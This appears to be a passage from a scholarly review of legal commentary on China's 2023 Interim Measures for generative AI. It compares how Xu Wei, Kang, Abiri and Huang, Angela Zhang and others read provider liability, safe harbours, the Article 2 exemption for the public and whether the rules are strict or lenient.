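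Xu Wei admits that the low damages have a drawback. If a model harms thousands of people slightly and few of them sue, private claims will not make its provider more careful, and Xu Wei concludes that only public penalties can. This is a better argument for the duties in the Measures than most of their supporters offer. Xu Wei also treats a breach of the rules on lawful data or labelling as evidence of negligence, so the Measures can matter in a civil case. Xu Wei's position on fault is less consistent. The 2025 article says that a provider is often not at fault, and therefore not liable, before it receives a notice, which is hard to reconcile with liability without fault.

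Wang Chongmin and Gu Jiayuan (2026) propose in *Typological Reconstruction of Safe Harbor Rules for Generative AI Service Providers* that the safe harbour should vary with the output. When the model has barely altered the user's input, they see a high risk of infringement and would require the provider to warn users and promptly block infringing content.

### Generating a text and spreading it

Kang would regulate the generation of content lightly and its spread strictly, because the provider and the user make an answer together, and a rumour that stays in one person's chat does less harm than one posted to a million followers. Article 4 of the Measures makes no such distinction and bans the content as soon as someone generates it.

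Xu Wei's work contains both support for this idea and an objection to it. Private conversations limit the damage, but anyone can ask the same question, so Xu Wei treats private information as publicly disclosed once a model generates it, even if only one user has seen it. A popular chatbot can repeat a falsehood to thousands of people separately without anyone forwarding it. Kang's line works well for a user who asks for a forbidden text at home and keeps it there, but less well for a fault in the model.

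The Beijing Institute of Technology article proposes a system that continually evaluates content and feeds the results back. The proposal draws on constitutional AI, a training method in which a model assesses its own answers against written principles. Such a system would help a provider prevent bad answers, but the proposal leaves open who is liable for those that still reach users.

Han's essay does not discuss content producer responsibility. Xu Wei cites an earlier article by Han, *人工智能法律主体批判* ("A Critique of AI as a Legal Subject", 2019), for the point that Chinese law does not recognise AI as a legal subject. Some person or company must therefore bear responsibility, but this point does not determine which one.

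### Strict or lenient?

Abiri and Huang think the Measures are a deliberate brake on generative AI. In their account, China tolerated and even encouraged internet companies that tested the limits of the law, then turned to prevention as the political stakes rose. They see generative AI as a severe case because it can produce convincing text faster than censors can check it. They expect the rules to slow China's AI development and welcome this, since it could relieve the pressure on other countries to race.

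Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), reads the same rules as encouragement to industry. She argues that Chinese laws often matter less for their sanctions than for what they signal to officials, courts and investors. The Measures mostly repeat existing duties, and by cutting provisions from the April draft, the government signaled to companies that the advocates of growth had won. It had reasons to send that message in July 2023. Its crackdown on technology firms had cut their market value by more than a trillion dollars, youth unemployment had passed 20 percent, and the state both invested in AI and bought it.

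Abiri and Huang both teach at mainland Chinese universities, although a Harvard journal published their work. Angela Zhang was at the University of Hong Kong when she wrote and was about to move to the University of Southern California.

Scholars disagree about the phrase "effective measures". Abiri and Huang write that Chinese law tends to judge effectiveness by results, as in its law on noise pollution, and that the Measures do not excuse a provider that took due care. Angela Zhang reads the phrase as closer to a negligence standard. Her reading is more convincing because the CAC softened the April draft's wording on accuracy, which would have been pointless if only results counted. Abiri and Huang themselves later describe the new benchmarks as relative, not absolute.

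They also disagree about who counts as "the public". Angela Zhang reads the exemption in Article 2 as covering applications for enterprises. Abiri and Huang in effect argue that "the public" in Chinese law can include companies, so a foreign supplier of business software falls under the Measures unless its customers are fixed in advance. The expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account favours the exemption but is not legally binding.

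Some of the harshest Chinese criticism concerns only the April draft. Su Yu of the People's Public Security University, speaking at the same seminar as Xu Ke, counted six overlapping layers of protection in the draft, from control of training data to control of output, and thought some were redundant. Wang Liming warned that strict liability would hold back innovation and suggested reducing liability for unavoidable technical flaws, as the law does for doctors. The criminal lawyer Liu Yanhong, however, supported prevention because ChatGPT could produce too much false information to check.

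The final text met some of the critics' demands. In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, Kawashima (2025) of Kobe University describes a sharp turn from a draft dominated by control to a regulation that gives more weight to innovation.

Chinese state media presented the result as a balance. *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance* (Gong, August 2023) quoted Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University, who saw regulators becoming more flexible in response to an unpredictable technology. Yin Ximing, of Beijing Institute of Technology, went further and said that a registration system does not restrict innovation as long as companies uphold trust and safety. That description does not fit the filing well. Although Angela Zhang writes of leniency, she calls the filing a licence and says no other country requires one for such services.

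Regulators have since let so many services complete their filings that a deliberate slowdown seems unlikely. But the tests on political content have remained demanding, which fits Angela Zhang's prediction that the authorities would focus on content and be lenient with large companies on most other matters. She worries that this leaves dangers unregulated until an accident happens. She also notes that rules labelled "interim" give investors little assurance, because the government can tighten them again.

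Han's essay does not call the Measures strict or lenient. Like Angela Zhang, it traces the character of the rules to the CAC's remit, though Zhang is explaining their emphasis on content. Her account complicates Han's because she describes the final text as a compromise between the CAC and other agencies, including the industry ministry, whose interests extend well beyond online services. The other agencies may have insisted that the CAC keep to its own field. That would explain why the final text no longer mentions products, and it would support Han, but neither author documents the negotiations.
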